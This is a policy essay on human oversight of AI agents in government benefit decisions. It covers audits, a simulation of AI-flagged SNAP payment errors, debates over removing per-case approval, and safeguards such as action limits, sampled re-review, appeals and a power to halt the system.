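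The argument for independent audits is that agencies have reasons to go easy on themselves. The Government of Canada (2025) wrote its guide to peer review of automated decision systems for departments that commission the reviews themselves. Under the EU AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems assess their own products. Outside auditors can be blunter. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, for instance, concluded that it was unclear whom the city's algorithm register should inform.

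Auditors also need expertise and influence. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs a technology and cybersecurity team at the US Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, as saying that government lacks "enough oversight or ability to truly understand the technology". Australia's ombudsman had the chance to examine Robodebt while it was running, but the scheme continued.

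### A simulation of food-benefit errors

Chohlas-Wood's simulation compares ways to choose which SNAP cases an experienced reviewer should check before the state pays. A risk score can rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer must then search for the error. A large language model could instead read the file and flag a specific discrepancy, such as wages that do not match a payslip. The simulation uses real payment records but assumes the rates at which AI and reviewers find and correct errors.

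The simulation's main version assumes that AI flags 80 percent of the errors visible in the file, that 80 percent of its flags are right, and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they examine. For every 100 visible errors, the AI would raise 100 flags, of which 80 would be right, and reviewers would correct 64 errors. Checking the flags at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours, or about eight minutes per corrected error. Without flags, the simulation assumes that reviewers spend ten minutes checking one part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50 percent chance of correcting any errors in it. If one in five of those parts contained an error, reviewers would spend 100 minutes per corrected error.

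In the simulation, a false flag wastes time but never leads a reviewer to change a correct payment. Even if reviewers wrongly changed all 20 payments with false flags, they would still correct 64 errors and leave the unflagged payments alone.

AI cannot flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, so the combined approach also uses risk scores. Reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk. Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that start with an error rate of at least 6 percent, the combined approach brings 26 below 6 percent. Risk scores alone do so for 25, and AI flags alone for 19. In the 25 jurisdictions where risk scores alone and the combined approach both succeed, risk scores alone typically take about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

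The combined approach stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. AI flags alone were less dependable and succeeded in 14 to all 27 jurisdictions, depending on which errors the AI could detect. The cost figures leave out building the system and correcting the errors. The simulation does not measure delays, extra demands for documents or wrongful refusals, which could matter more to a hungry family than the state's error rate. A state could test the assumed rates on old files before paying for such a system.

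### The case for ending approval of every item

In the simulation, people check selected cases. Some officials want to go further and let AI agents act without anyone approving each step. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, said in 2026 that for some uses the human has to get out of the loop: "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor" (FedScoop, *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*). The department's truck and bus safety agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year but deals with around 7 million drivers, and it believes many fraudulent companies escape inspection. Saini wants agents to start with low-risk tasks such as requesting documents. If an employee spent five minutes approving one request per driver each year, the agency would need about 340 full-time staff for these approvals.

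Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contractors. Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and strong risk management. Other US officials disagree. An acting director at the Department of Energy said her part of the department would never remove people from the loop, and an adviser at the border agency compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult is still responsible.

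The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister announced that half of government sectors and services would use AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will introduce the agents in phases and judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards.

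It is unclear how much the agents will decide. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the strategy the cabinet approved in November describes models "supported by" AI agents. An official summed up the principle as "Human leads, AI enables" in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company's chief information officer, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI merely assists. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still limit full autonomy in complex areas.

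Critics sometimes underestimate the case for no longer requiring a reviewer to approve every decision. When a tool is accurate, reviewers can add more errors than they remove. Waiting for approval also harms people, especially those without money for food or rent. If four-minute approvals catch few errors, an agency could do more good by spending that time elsewhere.

### What would have to replace it

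The most important replacement for individual review is a limit on what the AI agent may do. For example, it could request documents and approve clear claims, but not refuse a claim, impose a fine or stop a payment. The agency could also cap the sums involved and the number of actions per day. Wrong approvals can still harm claimants if the state later reclaims the money, as the Dutch state did with years of parents' benefits. An agency that lets software approve claims should therefore bear the cost of overpayments to honest claimants.

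Staff would then decide a random sample of cases again. Spending 20 minutes on each of 5 percent of cases would average one minute per case overall, a quarter of the time needed to approve every case in four minutes. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and staff re-examine 50, a fault that affects 5 percent of decisions has a 92 percent chance of appearing in the first day's sample. A fault that affects 1 percent takes five days to reach the same chance. In either case, about 50 people would have received a faulty decision by then. Sampling therefore suits mistakes that the agency can reverse quickly, but it is a poor safeguard for decisions such as removing a child from home.

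People also need to be able to appeal to someone who can change the result, and payments of essential benefits should continue until that person decides. The agency should analyse appeals together to find common faults, but it cannot rely on appeals as its main warning because many people with a good case never appeal.

Finally, someone must have the power to halt the system. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion article, argues that agencies should name this official before launch. That power is of little use unless people can do the work by hand while the system is off. Sampling, appeals and a manual fallback all need trained people, which is the main weakness in Rojas's argument from staff cuts. An agency can save staff time by ending universal approval, but to be safe it must use some of that time for these tasks.

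### Decisions to reserve for people

Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian digital minister, called the UAE's plan reckless in an April 2026 commentary. They argue that an AI agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, and that a chain of automated steps makes the cause hard to trace. In their view, people must then prove that the state is wrong. They imagine a mother whose childcare benefit stops and whose appeal passes from one automated system to another. They also object to judging ministries by how quickly they adopt AI.

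The evidence comes from failures such as Robodebt, which used a crude rule and no AI agents. It supports the points about scale and the burden of proof better than the point about tracing causes. An agency can require an agent to log each step, but the log may not show why the agent took it. These failures also don't show that human approval of each case would have helped.

The stronger reason to reserve a decision for people is that it requires weighing conflicting aims in an individual's circumstances. Green's table reserves decisions that need much discretion for people, however good the tool. Software could work out whether a household's income is below a limit, but deciding whether to take a child from its parents requires judgement about that family. When the state does something so serious, the family should also be able to question the person who decided. Grave and irreversible decisions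 should also stay with people because checking a sample of cases later, or hearing an appeal, cannot fully undo them.

Many decisions fall between these examples. A housing benefit refusal may follow from a simple rule but can lead to an eviction. Letting software approve claims but leaving refusals to people is a reasonable compromise if those people have time to read the file.

### Who should do what

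The housing benefit agency could adopt this compromise. Suppose an AI agent approves clear claims and sends every claim it would refuse to a caseworker. The duties could then look like this:

| Who | Before launch | While the agent runs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Tries the system on old files and reports how long a proper check takes | Reads the full file before refusing a claim; reports odd results | Corrects the claim and tells the tribunal what they read |
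| Manager | Sets the time per file from those tests | Plants errors; monitors catch and override rates | Finds everyone with the same problem |
| Agency head | Signs and publishes the justification | Publishes error rates; keeps enough staff to work without the agent | Halts the agent and pays what the agency owes |
| Vendor | Discloses known faults in plain language | Warns of updates and new faults; keeps logs | Repairs the fault and opens its records to the auditor |
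| Auditor | Repeats the main tests independently | Decides a random sample of approvals and refusals again | Reports publicly who knew of the fault, and when |
| Legislature | Decides what the agent may do; approves and funds the plan | Examines the published results every year | Questions the minister and changes the law if necessary |

In the cleaner's case, the vendor would have told the agency about back pay before launch, and the manager would have planted files with large one-off payments. If caseworkers had caught only 60 percent of the errors in those files, the manager would have had to give them more time or ask the agency head to suspend the system. The caseworker's duty is demanding but fair, because the manager has shown that a person can perform it in the time available.

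The agency head's duty to halt the system is the duty most likely to fail. In the UAE, the minister or head of each government body also leads its team for adopting AI agents, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Someone whose performance depends on adoption has a reason to wait for more evidence before halting the system. The legislature could therefore set a limit in advance, such as a catch rate below 80 percent for two months in a row, and let the auditor suspend the agent if the agency head does not.
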